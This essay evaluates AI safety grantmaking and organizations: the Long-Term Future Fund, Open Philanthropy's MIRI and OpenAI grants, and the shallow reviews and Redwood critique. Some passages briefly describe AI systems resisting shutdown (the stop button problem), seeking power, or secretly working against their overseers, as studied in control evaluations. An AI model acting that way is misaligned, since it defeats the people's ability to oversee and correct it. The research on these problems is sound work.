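Where the fund had recorded no forecast, Sempere had to supply one himself two years later, when he already knew something about the result. His ratings are also hard to compare with one another because they depend on what the fund had hoped for. A grant that produced a decent paper was "not as successful as hoped for" if the fund had hoped for a breakthrough, but "more successful than expected" if it had hoped for very little.

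In the discussion, he said that individuals had done better than organizations, though there were few organizations, and that conferences and workshops had generally done what they set out to do. He also said that less successful researchers seemed to have had vaguer plans, but acknowledged that he might be calling their plans vague because he knew they had failed.

This problem affects Sempere's observation about experience less, because a grantee's earlier work is on record. He found that people who had already done the kind of work they applied to do seemed to have done significantly better. Gooen, who read the full private version, had the same impression and found few surprises in it. Sempere suggested a model in which people first prove themselves by working for free and get paid later, though he thought this had tradeoffs. One obvious tradeoff is that a fund relying on this model would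 miss people who can't afford to work for free.

### What a success rate can show

Sempere found the success rate intuitively disappointing, but thought it might mean that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. One reader suspected that a fund with so many successes wasn't taking enough risk. Another set aside the six grants whose results were unknown and concluded that the fund's expectations had been well calibrated, because the rest split almost evenly (six better than expected, five as expected, six worse).

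Three hypothetical funds illustrate how little can be concluded from a success rate. Each makes 23 grants. A modest success is worth 1 unit, a hit 50, and a failure 0.

| Fund | Chance of a modest success | Chance of a hit | Success rate | Expected value of 23 grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 80% | 0% | 80% | 18.4 |
| Bold | 25% | 5% | 30% | 63.3 |
| Weak | 30% | 0% | 30% | 6.9 |

The bold fund fails far more often than the cautious one but has more than three times the expected impact, so a fund with a low success rate can still be very good at grantmaking. The weak fund has the same 30 percent success rate as the bold one but only about a ninth of its expected impact, so the success rate alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

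Knowing the size of each success would help distinguish the bold fund from the weak one, unless the bold fund had no hits (a 31 percent chance). Sempere's ratings don't rule out the cautious fund either, because the true success rate could be as high as 74 percent.

He doubted that a low success rate could be good news in itself. Failures could be encouraging, he argued, if grants came in three kinds (sure things, duds and golden tickets) and the sure things were worth much less than the average of the other two. He expected the results of real grants to be more continuous. An organization such as the Centre for the Governance of AI should produce results ranging from small to very large, so repeated failures would not make him more excited about it.

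The argument about calibration has a different weakness. The bold fund's grants are worth 2.75 units on average, but 95 percent of them produce 1 unit or nothing. Even if its managers predicted that average exactly, nearly all their grants would fall short of it. An even split between good and bad surprises therefore suggests that Sempere compared each grant with a typical result rather than with the average that a hits-based fund relies on.

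Some readers wanted more categories, including one for grants that did extremely well. Sempere agreed and said that leaving out total value was one of the things he liked least about the post. Another commenter pointed out that a single grant, even one rated "not as successful as hoped for", could have produced 99 percent of the impact without contradicting the table.

### Keeping the ratings private

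On the day he published the results, Sempere (2021), in *What should the norms around privacy and evaluation in the EA community*, described five options he had considered:

1. publish every evaluation
2. publish everything except the most embarrassing evaluations
3. publish only the positive evaluations and the summary
4. publish the summary and two evaluations, one of a fairly public figure and one of somebody who had given permission
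5. publish only the summary

He chose the fourth because it seemed the least risky. He thought most of the grantees had taken risky bets with a high expected value, and that a negative review might make people who had produced nothing feel worse or lead others to treat them badly. His evaluations were also speculative, and a mistake could do disproportionate harm to the person evaluated. He shared the full version with some of the fund's current members, some of whom found it at least somewhat useful.

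This protects the grantees but prevents readers from checking the ratings. Both published examples are successes, so readers can't see what he counted as a failure. Sempere recognized that publishing more would let readers point out his errors. Eight days later he estimated that the evaluation contained two significant mistakes and half a dozen minor ones, but he didn't identify them. If each significant mistake caused one grant to be wrongly counted as a success or wrongly left out, the number of successes could be from 9 to 13, or 39 to 57 percent of the 23, before considering the unknown grants.

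Replies to his question didn't settle on a rule. Larks thought any organization asking the public for money could fairly be evaluated in public, but was unsure about one funded by a fund that asks the public. One person suggested letting grantees veto publication, in which case the evaluator would report only whether the result was positive or negative, without naming the grantee. Another worried that public evaluations would discourage applications, especially to speculative funds, where a failed project can easily look like wasted money to outsiders. According to a further reply, a candid review of one person can look like an attack, but is less likely to when it appears with twenty others.

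Aaron Gertler thought the amount of evidence mattered. If a quick search found nothing about a grant, he would write that he didn't know what had happened, since even an author who never delivered a book might have fallen ill. But if he found nothing for seven grants out of ten, he would think less of the whole round. One person who had received a grant in 2019 gave permission to publish their evaluation.

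### From grants to organizations

Later that month, Sempere (2021), in *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, examined a dozen groups concerned with the long-run future. He mostly avoided groups Larks had already covered, and he left out funders, including the Long-Term Future Fund. For each group, he listed the questions one would have to answer to quantify its impact, then answered them tentatively. He did not produce numbers that would let him rank the groups, and he warned readers against using the evaluations for real decisions.

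Sempere's clearest result concerned ALLFED, a group that plans how to feed people after a nuclear war. ALLFED's model gave about 95 percent confidence that extra money would do more good there than in AI safety, but with Sempere's inputs it gave about 50 percent. He strongly disagreed with several of ALLFED's estimates, but thought the case for having some organization in this area was fairly solid. He was less sure that ALLFED was the right one, because some colleagues doubted its competence. He reported that ALLFED had not answered his questions about its budget and staff. ALLFED replied under the post that it could find no record of his questions.

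Sempere's estimate for LessWrong depends heavily on his assumption that 100 votes on posts represent two weeks of a researcher's work. The site's roughly 40,000 votes in 2020 would then represent about 17 years of research, produced with a staff of about six. If 100 votes represented half a week, the total would be about four years, less than the staff worked that year. He treated the calculation as a check on his intuition, and asked whether people would have written many of the posts elsewhere anyway.

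For some groups, the evaluator relied on other people's opinions or his own values. He found that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, gave careful testimony to Congress, but he couldn't tell whether it had changed policy. So he gave weight to Open Philanthropy's decision to add $8 million in 2021 to its initial $55 million, although this is mainly evidence that the funder still approved of its own grant. At Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, he skimmed the researchers' past work and classed about 5 as aligned with longtermist aims, 4 as uncertain and 14 as unaligned or unproductive. Commenters called this "almost unfairly subjective".

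Sempere's entry on the Future of Life Institute shows how view counts can mislead. The institute's film about small autonomous weapons reached a million views on YouTube and might have looked like a success by cost per view. But according to a 2018 talk by Seth Baum that Sempere quotes, many important people in international security received it poorly, which made it harder for its makers to reach them.

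In discussing the new Simon Institute for Long-Term Governance, Sempere applied the heavy-tailed argument to organizations. If a few new groups achieve far more than the rest, donors should fund many new groups, then stop funding most of them after perhaps two years, once they know more. Somebody has to check on the groups at that point, and he noted that longtermist donors have no measure as reliable as a startup's revenue.

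No regular evaluator of such groups followed. Eevee (2023) asked about this in the Forum post *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?* Larks answered that he had done a version of the job for years, that it had become a huge amount of "somewhat painful work", and that he had never been sure how many people it helped.

### The $100,000 video game

In 2024 a Forum user called Nicolae looked up some of the grants in the EA Funds database. The resulting post, *Review of Past Grants* (Nicolae, 2024), had appeared by 12 June. It discussed a July 2022 grant of $100,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund to Lone Pine Games, to develop and market a game about the stop button problem. The problem is that an AI system with a goal has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off.

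Almost two years later, Nicolae could find no mention of the game outside the fund's own database. The company had released only a city-building game, in 2020, which it had since abandoned. Nicolae also doubted that the AI safety game would have been worth the money even if it had been released, because Miles had already explained the problem in videos in 2017 and $100,000 might instead have saved 20 to 30 children's lives.

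The grant's main evaluator at the fund replied that the creator didn't seem to have done very much with the money, though something might still appear, and called the grant "bad in-retrospect". The evaluator would probably not make it again, partly because of the lack of output and partly because money had become scarcer. In July 2022 the movement had more money than good projects. Some of that money came from the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed that November. The evaluator added that most early-stage projects of this kind produce nothing, and that donors who want GiveWell's level of rigour should not give to the fund.

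The lack of a finished game is evidence of how the grant turned out, and the abundance of money is a reason why a doubtful project might have been acceptable when the grant was made. Neither shows whether a finished game would have done any good. Another of the fund's managers was sceptical because *Universal Paperclips*, a well-made game about a dangerous AI, had attracted 450,000 players in 11 days and, as far as this manager knew, had persuaded nobody to work on AI safety. The evaluator guessed that *Universal Paperclips* was worth more than $100,000 and knew several people who had learned safety ideas from it. Nobody had survey data to settle the question.

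Someone else from the fund said that grantees send progress reports every six months, but that the fund had not paid this grant in stages. The fund believed the grantee had worked the promised hours, and was reluctant to demand money back for poor results unless both sides had agreed in advance on what counted as satisfactory progress.

Nicolae chose this grant because the recipient was a company, and reported finding many worse cases among individuals but did not name them. A single grant was a much narrower sample than Sempere's two whole rounds, and several commenters asked for a wider evaluation. One proposed spending 2 percent of the fund's money on an outside evaluator, and estimated that this would cost $60,000 for three years of grants, assuming $1 million a year. But the fund paid out $12.16 million between January 2022 and April 2023, and 2 percent of that is about $243,000.

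## How Open Philanthropy has judged its own AI safety grants

In 2016, before deciding how much to give MIRI, Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for unpublished work, paid experts to read it and questioned MIRI for hours. It published much of what it learned. By contrast, an outsider who searches the web for a grantee, as Sempere did, finds only what the grantee has left online.

### The reviews of MIRI's papers

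At Open Philanthropy's request, MIRI picked five of its best recent papers and results, favouring work by newer staff. All five belonged to its theoretical "agent foundations" research. Four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) reviewed the four written papers, two advisers to each. Open Philanthropy also hired seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. The fifth result, on logical induction, was still unwritten and confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand why MIRI thought its agenda would make AI safer.

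Open Philanthropy called the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive" and compared the total to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers also agreed strongly that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the method behind today's chatbots, led to transformative AI within 20 years.

The individual reviews are less uniform than the summary. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) starts with a paper on programs that check their own replacements. Suppose a program installs a new version of itself only after proving that the new version is safe. The new version must be able to check its own successor, so the program has to reason about a proof-checker much like itself, and Gödel's theorems limit what a logical system can prove about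 its own reliability. The paper implemented a partial workaround, in which a system could verify a chain of successors of any chosen length if its users accepted a stronger assumption about infinite sets for each additional successor.

The external reviewer guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. One of the funder's advisers called it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it "less promising than usual" as safety research because future AI systems would probably rely on rules of thumb more than on proofs. The other adviser rated it "fairly typical".

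Another paper, *Inductive Coherence*, dealt with the same problem as *Logical Induction*, which is how to assign probabilities to unproved statements. For example, a sensible reasoner might give a 1 in 10 chance that some very distant digit of pi is a 7, although the answer is already fixed. One external reviewer objected that the paper's method was far too slow. Its running time grew double-exponentially, or roughly as 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, which is about 4 billion steps when *n* is 5 and a number with 309 digits when *n* is 10. The reviewer also suspected that there was no way to tell how close an early answer was to the final one.

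Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, replied in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016) that MIRI wasn't looking for practical algorithms. Earlier theories of ideal reasoning could not be computed at all, so he counted even a very slow method as progress. He agreed that *Inductive Coherence* wasn't particularly compelling alone. Its method respected the logical relations between statements, a second paper's method learned from patterns such as the digits of pi, and the simplest ways of doing each turned out to conflict. Attempts to combine them had led to logical induction.

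MIRI had also predicted, before the reviews, that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without far more discussion than they had time for, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that was right, the reviews provided almost no evidence about MIRI's progress. For example, if reviewers had an 80 percent chance of being unimpressed by substantial progress and a 90 percent chance of being unimpressed without it, their being unimpressed would lower a funder's estimate that MIRI had made such progress only from 50 to 47 percent. Open Philanthropy acknowledged the prediction and replied that it saw no compelling alternative to the conversations it was already having.

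### From $500,000 to $7.7 million

A grant of $1.5 million a year for two years would have closed much of MIRI's funding gap and paid for four to six more researchers. Open Philanthropy rejected this because it had doubts about the research, but it still wanted to give something. It was unsure of its assessment, partly because Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these problems longest, tended to be the most optimistic. It also wanted to credit MIRI for describing the alignment problem years before most others took an interest, and it counted part of the money as a "participation grant" for the time MIRI's senior staff had spent on the review.

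Open Philanthropy thought it could defend any figure from zero to $1.5 million a year, and chose $500,000 as the amount that best signalled its attitude. It also wrote that it was unlikely to still be renewing the grant in two or three years without a stronger case for the research, a prediction readers could later check.

The increase came after one year. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) attributes it to a very positive review of logical induction by an outstanding machine learning researcher with an interest in safety. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone so well qualified who was so excited about MIRI's work. It had also made more grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like an outsized endorsement. It remained sceptical because of most of its advisers' opinions, but it was more confident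 that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

One enthusiastic reviewer is weak evidence about the average quality of MIRI's work, and a funder that keeps asking people will eventually find an enthusiast. But the new reviewer judged the result that the 2016 outside reviewers never saw, and a funder looking for hits has reason to care more about a small chance of great value than about the average opinion.

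| Year | Grant to MIRI | How the funder settled the amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | Staff chose a signal between nothing and full funding |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 over three years | Staff aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 over two years | A committee averaged its members' votes |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | The same committee combined its members' judgments |

The committee consisted of staff and trusted outside advisers, according to the explanation that MIRI (2019) quoted when it announced the grant. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) names the committee as the grant's investigator; Nick Beckstead had filled that role in 2016. Averaging is a reasonable way to set a grant's size, but it doesn't explain the amount, and outsiders can't see which members wanted more or why. For the 2020 grant, which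 was nearly three times as large as the one before, Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as it had in earlier write-ups. By then, outsiders could no longer repeat the 2016 exercise because of MIRI's secrecy policy.

Open Philanthropy reviewed at least one of its early AI grants, the $1,186,000 it added in 2015 to a research competition run by the Future of Life Institute. About a year and a half into the projects, Open Philanthropy (2017) asked whether the competition had had the effects it expected, and which projects existed because of its money. Funders usually leave out the second question, which is about counterfactual impact. Dewey had been highly involved in running the competition before he joined Open Philanthropy, so he knew the projects well but was poorly placed to be neutral about them.

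### A board seat at OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a young nonprofit. This was 60 times Open Philanthropy's first grant to MIRI. *OpenAI General Support* (2017) justifies the grant more by the partnership with OpenAI than by what the money would fund. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research and serious analysis of future policy problems.

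Open Philanthropy reasoned that AI safety would matter most if transformative AI came within 20 years, and that OpenAI would then probably have far more influence than any group that worked only on reducing risk. It was right about OpenAI's importance, but that doesn't show that a seat on the board made OpenAI any safer.

The write-up disclosed that Amodei and Christiano, two of the four advisers who had reviewed MIRI's papers, were now OpenAI researchers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Outsiders also objected to the price. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) wrote that the grant was larger than all the funder's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that the money meant little to OpenAI and that the real benefit to it was the funder's public endorsement.

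Open Philanthropy promised to review its OpenAI grant informally each year and more deeply after three years, before any renewal. It would first ask whether the partnership had made "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities" or changed the funder's own thinking. Neither kind of review seems to be public. Karnofsky later told an interviewer that the board seat had let Open Philanthropy help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early time, and acknowledged that some people think OpenAI has been bad for the world.

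The fullest public defence is in a comment thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a reader asked what the funder had done with its seat on OpenAI's board. Someone who called the grant "our" decision replied that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance. This person had reread messages from the time and talked to Karnofsky, but said it is hard to show what any one board member changes. Another commenter remembered a member of the funder's staff saying that the seat had led to improvements. A confidentiality agreement kept her from describing them, so readers have little way to assess the claim.

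The thread was more useful on whether the $30 million did harm by speeding up OpenAI, and with it the race to build powerful AI. The defender saw effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without the grant. The defender thought it more likely that OpenAI would have raised money from investors sooner and set up its profit-making arm before 2019, so the grant might even have slowed things down.

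A critic compared AI research to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million a draw, with a 1 percent chance each time of a breakthrough that attracts large investors. On those invented numbers, 30 extra draws raise the chance of a breakthrough by 26 percentage points if OpenAI has no other money, by about 10 points if it can already afford 100 draws, and by about 1 point if it can afford 300. The harm therefore depends mostly on how much OpenAI could have raised elsewhere. The defender pointed out that its founding donors had pledged up to $1 billion. The funder's staff could guess better than anyone reading the thread whether those donors would have paid in time.

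### "Too slow"

Coefficient Giving's *Annual Reviews* shows that the funder has published a progress post every year since its review of 2016. Karnofsky's posts compared each year's progress with the goals he had announced for it. Alexander Berger, now the chief executive, has written more about changes of direction. For example, Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (2024) covers a decision to expand work on catastrophic risks.

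A year later, *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) reported that the funder had committed roughly $50 million to technical AI safety research in 2024. "In retrospect, I think that rate of spending was too slow," Berger wrote, and the funder was "now playing catchup". He explained that the funder had struggled to hire senior people with the right expertise, and one search for an outside leader had failed. It had also been disappointed by the returns on its earlier technical grants, and had been slow to notice that better AI systems were making such research more productive.

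Berger regretted the result and also criticized the decision, because he thought the funder had enough evidence to act sooner. His disappointment is a retrospective judgment on years of grants, but he did not say which grants he meant, so readers can't tell whether the researchers failed or the field was too young.

He also admitted that in recent years no one on the staff had clearly been in charge of information security, such as protecting AI models from theft, even though the funder had recognized its importance early. He hadn't predicted how well organized the opposition to AI safety laws would become in 2024, and wondered whether safety advocates had helped to provoke it.

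A year later Berger judged that the team "rose to meet the urgency of the moment" after its slow start. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), spending on technical safety went from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. The funder had therefore fixed the slow spending Berger had described, but most of the research will take longer to judge. Some work from earlier grants is already in use. Berger reported that the US and UK governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were using some of the benchmarks the funder had paid for.

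Berger's favourite success in the letter is ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), which trains people for research careers in AI safety. Open Philanthropy gave it $250,000 in 2019, when it was a side project by some Stanford-affiliated students. The first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each, and reports that over 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

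This is a large outcome from a small grant, the kind hits-based giving is meant to find. The 80 percent overstates what MATS caused, though. MATS accepts only 4 to 7 percent of applicants, and such strong, interested people would often have found another way into the field. If 60 percent of them would have entered it anyway, MATS brought in 20 people in every 100. Berger disclosed that his wife had recently joined the MATS staff.

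In 2016 Karnofsky estimated at least a 10 percent chance of transformative AI within 20 years. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen wrote that some of the funder's early views now seem "accurate or even conservative", and cited a forecasting site whose users expected artificial general intelligence around 2033. This checks an old forecast against a newer one, since transformative AI hasn't arrived yet. In the 2025 letter, however, Berger admitted that people who expected AI to advance quickly had been much more accurate than he had.

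### Grants declined

A funder can also make a mistake by rejecting a good grant. Some startup investors keep an *anti-portfolio*, a list of companies they turned down, usually to remember the ones that later succeeded. In 2022, the head of Open Philanthropy's longtermist movement-building team, which funded efforts to bring people into work on the long-run future, applied the idea to grants. She had published an account of the team's work that focused on its mistakes, and a reader asked what had gone well.

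She used the term for every grant the team had explicitly considered and not made, including those it was right to refuse. She was mostly very satisfied with both lists. As far as she could tell, grants with mediocre results far outnumbered grants the team had wrongly refused. She found about as many big missed opportunities as grants that did real harm, but only a few of each. She didn't name the grants.

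Her first comparison is hard to trust, because a funder hears about bad grants much more often than about good projects it refused. Suppose a funder supports 100 projects, of which 50 disappoint, and declines 100, of which 20 would have succeeded with its money. Grantees report back, so it learns about nearly all 50 disappointments. Perhaps 15 of the 20 good projects it declined never start, and it hears about three of the other five. It would count about 50 bad grants and only three bad refusals, when there were 20.

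The refusals Open Philanthropy hears about are the least harmful ones, because those projects found funding elsewhere and went ahead. The more harmful mistakes are refusals that kept a project from ever existing, and outsiders are even less able to find those than Open Philanthropy is.

### Inside and outside reviews

Open Philanthropy could learn far more about its grantees than Sempere could about the Long-Term Future Fund's. For example, it had a vote on OpenAI's board. Only an insider could have answered its question about OpenAI, but the agreements that gave Open Philanthropy access may also be why nobody has published an answer.

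Sempere had much less reason to want a good result than Open Philanthropy's programme officers did. An officer who reports that a grant failed is usually judging their own or a colleague's decision, and may need the grantee's cooperation next year. Staff at MIRI, OpenAI and the Future of Life Institute read the write-ups about them before publication, which catches errors but does little to encourage bluntness. Even so, the 2016 MIRI write-up was blunt. The 2025 letter, which describes the history of MATS, is also a recruitment notice and was published while the funder was looking for more donors.

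Sempere and Open Philanthropy both kept much of their assessments private. Sempere withheld 21 of his 23 ratings, but his published totals covered most of the grants in two rounds, whereas Open Philanthropy chose which grants to discuss. Berger wrote that its staff make and track predictions about the main outcomes of the grants they approve, but his post doesn't list those predictions and their results for AI safety grants. Such a list would let readers compare expectations with outcomes better than anything Sempere could reconstruct.

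Repeating Sempere's method on this funder would be difficult now, because an outsider would first need a complete list of its grants. The funder no longer has a single public database, and the one it had generally left out money from donors other than Good Ventures. Those other donors supplied about 15 percent of what the funder raised or directed in 2024.

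## Reviews of organizations and research agendas since 2022

In his reviews, Larks told donors what each organization was doing and whether it deserved their money. After he stopped for lack of time, other people took over parts of this work. Some surveyed the whole field without advising donors, others each investigated a single organization, and one published a list of places to donate.

### Twenty-four approaches in 75 hours

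*(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, 2022) covered 24 groups and research directions, from DeepMind's alignment teams to one person's summer project. Larsen wrote about 85 percent of it, mostly while he was a trainee at MATS. He and Lifland spent about 75 hours on it, or roughly three hours per entry. Most entries described the problem the researchers were working on, their approach and the number of people involved, followed by an opinion from Larsen, Lifland or both.

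The reviewers were judging the work's prospects, and they gave probabilities for several of their opinions. Larsen thought deep learning had about a 95 percent chance of scaling to human-level AI, and Lifland put the chance above 80 percent. Larsen therefore expected little from the main idea at CHAI, Stuart Russell's Berkeley group, because he thought it made most sense if human-level AI came from some other method. Lifland reached much the same conclusion. Larsen also put the chance that mathematical decision theory would prove useful for alignment below 10 percent.

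They differed more over Beth Barnes's project at the Alignment Research Center, which was building tests of how close a language model was to being able to seek power successfully. Lifland was very excited about it. Larsen thought there was about a 70 percent chance that AI capabilities would jump too quickly for such tests to help. The project later became METR, an independent nonprofit. Its growth fits Lifland's enthusiasm, but the jump Larsen thought likely could still come.

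The overview told donors which research Larsen and Lifland found promising, but it included no budgets or reserves and no advice on where to give. Larsen and Lifland expected to make mistakes and hoped readers would correct them. Some readers did, and the entries on the Center for AI Safety and the Center on Long-Term Risk changed after staff of both groups commented.

### The shallow reviews

In late 2023 Gavin Leech and a colleague published the first in a series of "shallow reviews" of technical AI safety. Leech argued that nobody could allocate resources well without knowing how they were already allocated, and that the field had almost no shared knowledge of who was doing what or which projects people had abandoned. The review covered research agendas, which may involve one person or several organizations.

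Leech included any agenda he had heard of that at least one person had recently worked on. He left out governance, secret research and most academic work not labeled as alignment. He wrote that nobody, including the reviewers, had read all the material, and that the post probably contained more than ten false claims.

Leech contrasted the post with Larks's reviews and wrote that "we're not primarily aiming to direct donations". But he suggested that grateful readers give to MATS or to one of three grantmakers, including the Long-Term Future Fund. Specialists at the grantmakers would choose where the money went.

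Redwood Research, a nonprofit lab in Berkeley, had an entry for its work on *control evaluations*. These test whether a company's precautions would catch an AI system that was secretly working against it. The testers swap in a deliberately misaligned model and see whether the precautions expose it before a simulated catastrophe. The entry recorded:

- a summary and a *theory of change* (how the work is supposed to reduce risk)
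- the names of three researchers and an estimate of ten full-time staff, with a question mark
- one long post, with another on the way
- a link to criticism of Redwood in general
- the funder, Open Philanthropy, and resources of $5.3 million

The $5.3 million was Redwood's whole budget for the previous year. It appeared again under another Redwood project, with an estimated 2.5 staff, so anyone adding up the entries would count the money twice. Other figures can't be complete. The entry for Timaeus listed ten people and $145,000, or $14,500 each. The entry for one researcher listed $86,000 from Lightspeed Grants and a question mark for his outputs, which might have meant that he had produced nothing, that it was too early, or that Leech hadn't found the work.

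Every entry also had a line for five qualities that Eliezer Yudkowsky thought a safety project needed, such as trustworthy leadership and good security. Leech didn't score anyone on them, but included the line to remind readers how little people in the field often know about one another.

### From one man's list to a database

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the third and latest edition, covers the year to 30 November 2025. Arb Research produced it with funding from Coefficient Giving, which also funds much of the work listed. This conflict of interest would be serious in a ranking but matters less here because the review gives no grades, although the reviewers still choose which papers and critics to list.

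The reviewers processed every alignment paper on the main preprint server, every post on the Alignment Forum (a site for technical discussion) and a year of Twitter, where previously they had relied on what Leech had heard of. They collected more than 2,000 links and kept about 700. They spent about two hours on each entry and described themselves as non-specialists in almost all of the material. They published the data as a spreadsheet so that others could sort it.

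A new label in the entries lists the standard alignment problems that an agenda would help with if it succeeded, such as an AI system fooling its human supervisors. Another records how optimistic the approach is, since a method that works in the average case may fail in the worst one. Staff numbers were still rough. For example, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates on its website that 2 to 20 full-time people work on using weaker models to supervise stronger ones.

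Funding became harder to trace in these reviews. The 2025 entry on *unlearning* (removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model) names several funders, including Coefficient Giving and the UK's AI Safety Institute, but gives no amounts. Readers therefore can't compare the 18 outputs it lists with their cost, whereas Larks could compare an organization's papers with its spending.

Comparing editions of the review is more informative than reading one. In 2023, control evaluations were a Redwood project with one long post. In 2025, control had its own entry with 22 outputs, so other people had probably taken up the idea. That uptake is an outcome, but the count doesn't show that control makes any AI system safer. The review lists 57 outputs for attempts to make current models misbehave and 4 for research on whether an AI system that modifies itself would stay safe. The reviewers admit that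 they mostly capture problems on which someone can already write a paper, so a low count may only mean that a problem is hard.

The 2025 edition also has a "graveyard" of inactive agendas and a list of organizations that were active but had published nothing the reviewers knew of. Larks had struggled to assess MIRI for the same reason when it stopped publishing. Neither list shows whether the money was well spent. An agenda can end because it failed, because its only researcher took another job, or because it succeeded and companies absorbed it.

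Processing so much material introduced new errors. A commenter from AE Studio, which had its own entry, reported that the three outputs listed for the company had working links but invented titles. The entry also cited a critique that didn't seem to exist, at a web address that looked like a placeholder from a language model. The commenter couldn't tell how many other entries had the same fault. The reviewers told another reader that they had written the review themselves and had explained where they used language models.

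Such mistakes are serious in a reference work, and few subjects will check their entries this carefully. The reviewers are now considering a version that updates continuously instead of once a year. It could be more accurate, but they would need to keep dated copies so readers could still see what changed from year to year.

### Redwood Research: $21 million and two conference papers

In March 2023 an anonymous group called Omega began *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, a series on organizations that had received more than $10 million a year. The first post reviewed Redwood, which had opened in 2021. Omega consisted of two technical safety researchers, one with over four years' experience, and others who knew the field's Bay Area community. They withheld their names because they thought signing would be professionally unwise. They spent at least 50 hours on the post and sent Redwood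 a draft before publishing it.

Redwood had received just over $21 million, nearly all of it in two $10 million grants from Open Philanthropy. About a third paid for Constellation, an office that Redwood ran for several organizations. Omega listed six research projects, two of which had become conference papers, and concluded that the output was "underwhelming given the amount of money and staff time invested". Some of Omega's reviewers had also seen unpublished research, which they thought was generally worse.

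Omega compared Redwood with two university groups.

| Group | Approximate funding per year | Research staff |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood, including Constellation | $10.6 million | 6 to 15 |
| Redwood's own operations | $6.6 million to $7 million | 6 to 15 |
| CHAI | $3 million | 24 |
| Jacob Steinhardt's lab at Berkeley | $0.4 million | 10 |

Omega wrote that Redwood had 3.5 times CHAI's funding without 3.5 times its output. The funding ratio falls to about 2.2 if Constellation's costs are not counted as research spending. But Omega believed that only about half of CHAI's researchers worked on existential risk, and if half of CHAI's money went to that work, Redwood had about 4.4 times as much for it. Salaries explain some of the difference in cost per person, since Omega estimated that a Bay Area academic researcher earned $40,000 to $50,000 and a junior or mid-level Redwood engineer $150,000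 to $250,000.

Omega's comparison of the papers' quality was weaker. It judged Redwood's best paper no more impressive than two cheaper ones, the first mainly by two independent researchers and the second by two doctoral students. Nuño Sempere replied that the argument was missing steps. Neel Nanda, who had worked on the first of the cheaper papers, was flattered but thought the argument was poor and somewhat unfair.

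Omega admitted that it had picked the best work from academia and independent research. Selecting work this way can greatly understate the cost of funding it. If 100 small projects cost $100,000 each and two turn out as good as Redwood's best paper, a funder who couldn't identify those two in advance would have to spend $10 million to get them, rather than $200,000.

### Was the failure predictable?

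In its first big project, Redwood tried to train a language model that would never continue a story with somebody getting injured. The researchers hoped to show that a system could avoid a hard-to-define kind of failure with extreme reliability. They fell well short, and still found failures in random samples of the model's output. Omega called this "wholly unsurprising", since hundreds of researchers had spent almost a decade failing at similar problems. It blamed the outcome partly on a shortage of senior machine learning researchers.

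Steinhardt, who had advised Redwood, objected that this way of judging would make any ambitious research look bad. People had told him that many of his own most successful projects would fail, and if the projects had failed, those warnings would have looked wise. He thought Redwood had chosen a good problem but executed the project badly. In his view, the team should have recognized within a month or two that its approach wasn't working, and was slow to do so partly because it didn't know the existing literature.

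He distinguishes judging a decision by what was known at the time from judging it by its result. The project's failure is not evidence that Redwood was wrong to try it, but the months Redwood spent on it after the warning signs appeared do count against its management. Omega replied that it had never meant to criticize the choice of problem, and revised the section.

When Redwood launched, Paul Christiano, who later sat on its board, saw a good chance that it would significantly increase the amount of useful applied alignment work over the next five to ten years. Omega reviewed Redwood two years after its launch.

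### Where the money would have gone

In the comments, Omega estimated that Redwood could have produced research of at least the same quality and quantity for $4 million to $8 million over two years, instead of about $14 million. It thought as much as 25 to 30 percent of the spending went to expanding projects before Redwood had a research agenda it was confident in.

Nanda doubted that Open Philanthropy would have given Redwood's funding to other labs if Redwood had not existed, because the funder had more money than it knew how to spend and too few people to assess grants. Steinhardt replied that Redwood had also taken up grantmakers' time. He was disappointed that Open Philanthropy had passed over academics whom he considered obvious choices.

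An Open Philanthropy grantmaker then explained that Steinhardt had sent a list of promising academics in late 2022, when the grantmaker was busy with applicants who had lost money in the collapse of FTX. Nobody had rejected the academics, but the grantmaker hadn't contacted them and later thought that at least a few should have heard sooner. This supports Nanda's point about scarce staff. Funders rarely publish this kind of mistake because there is no rejection to record.

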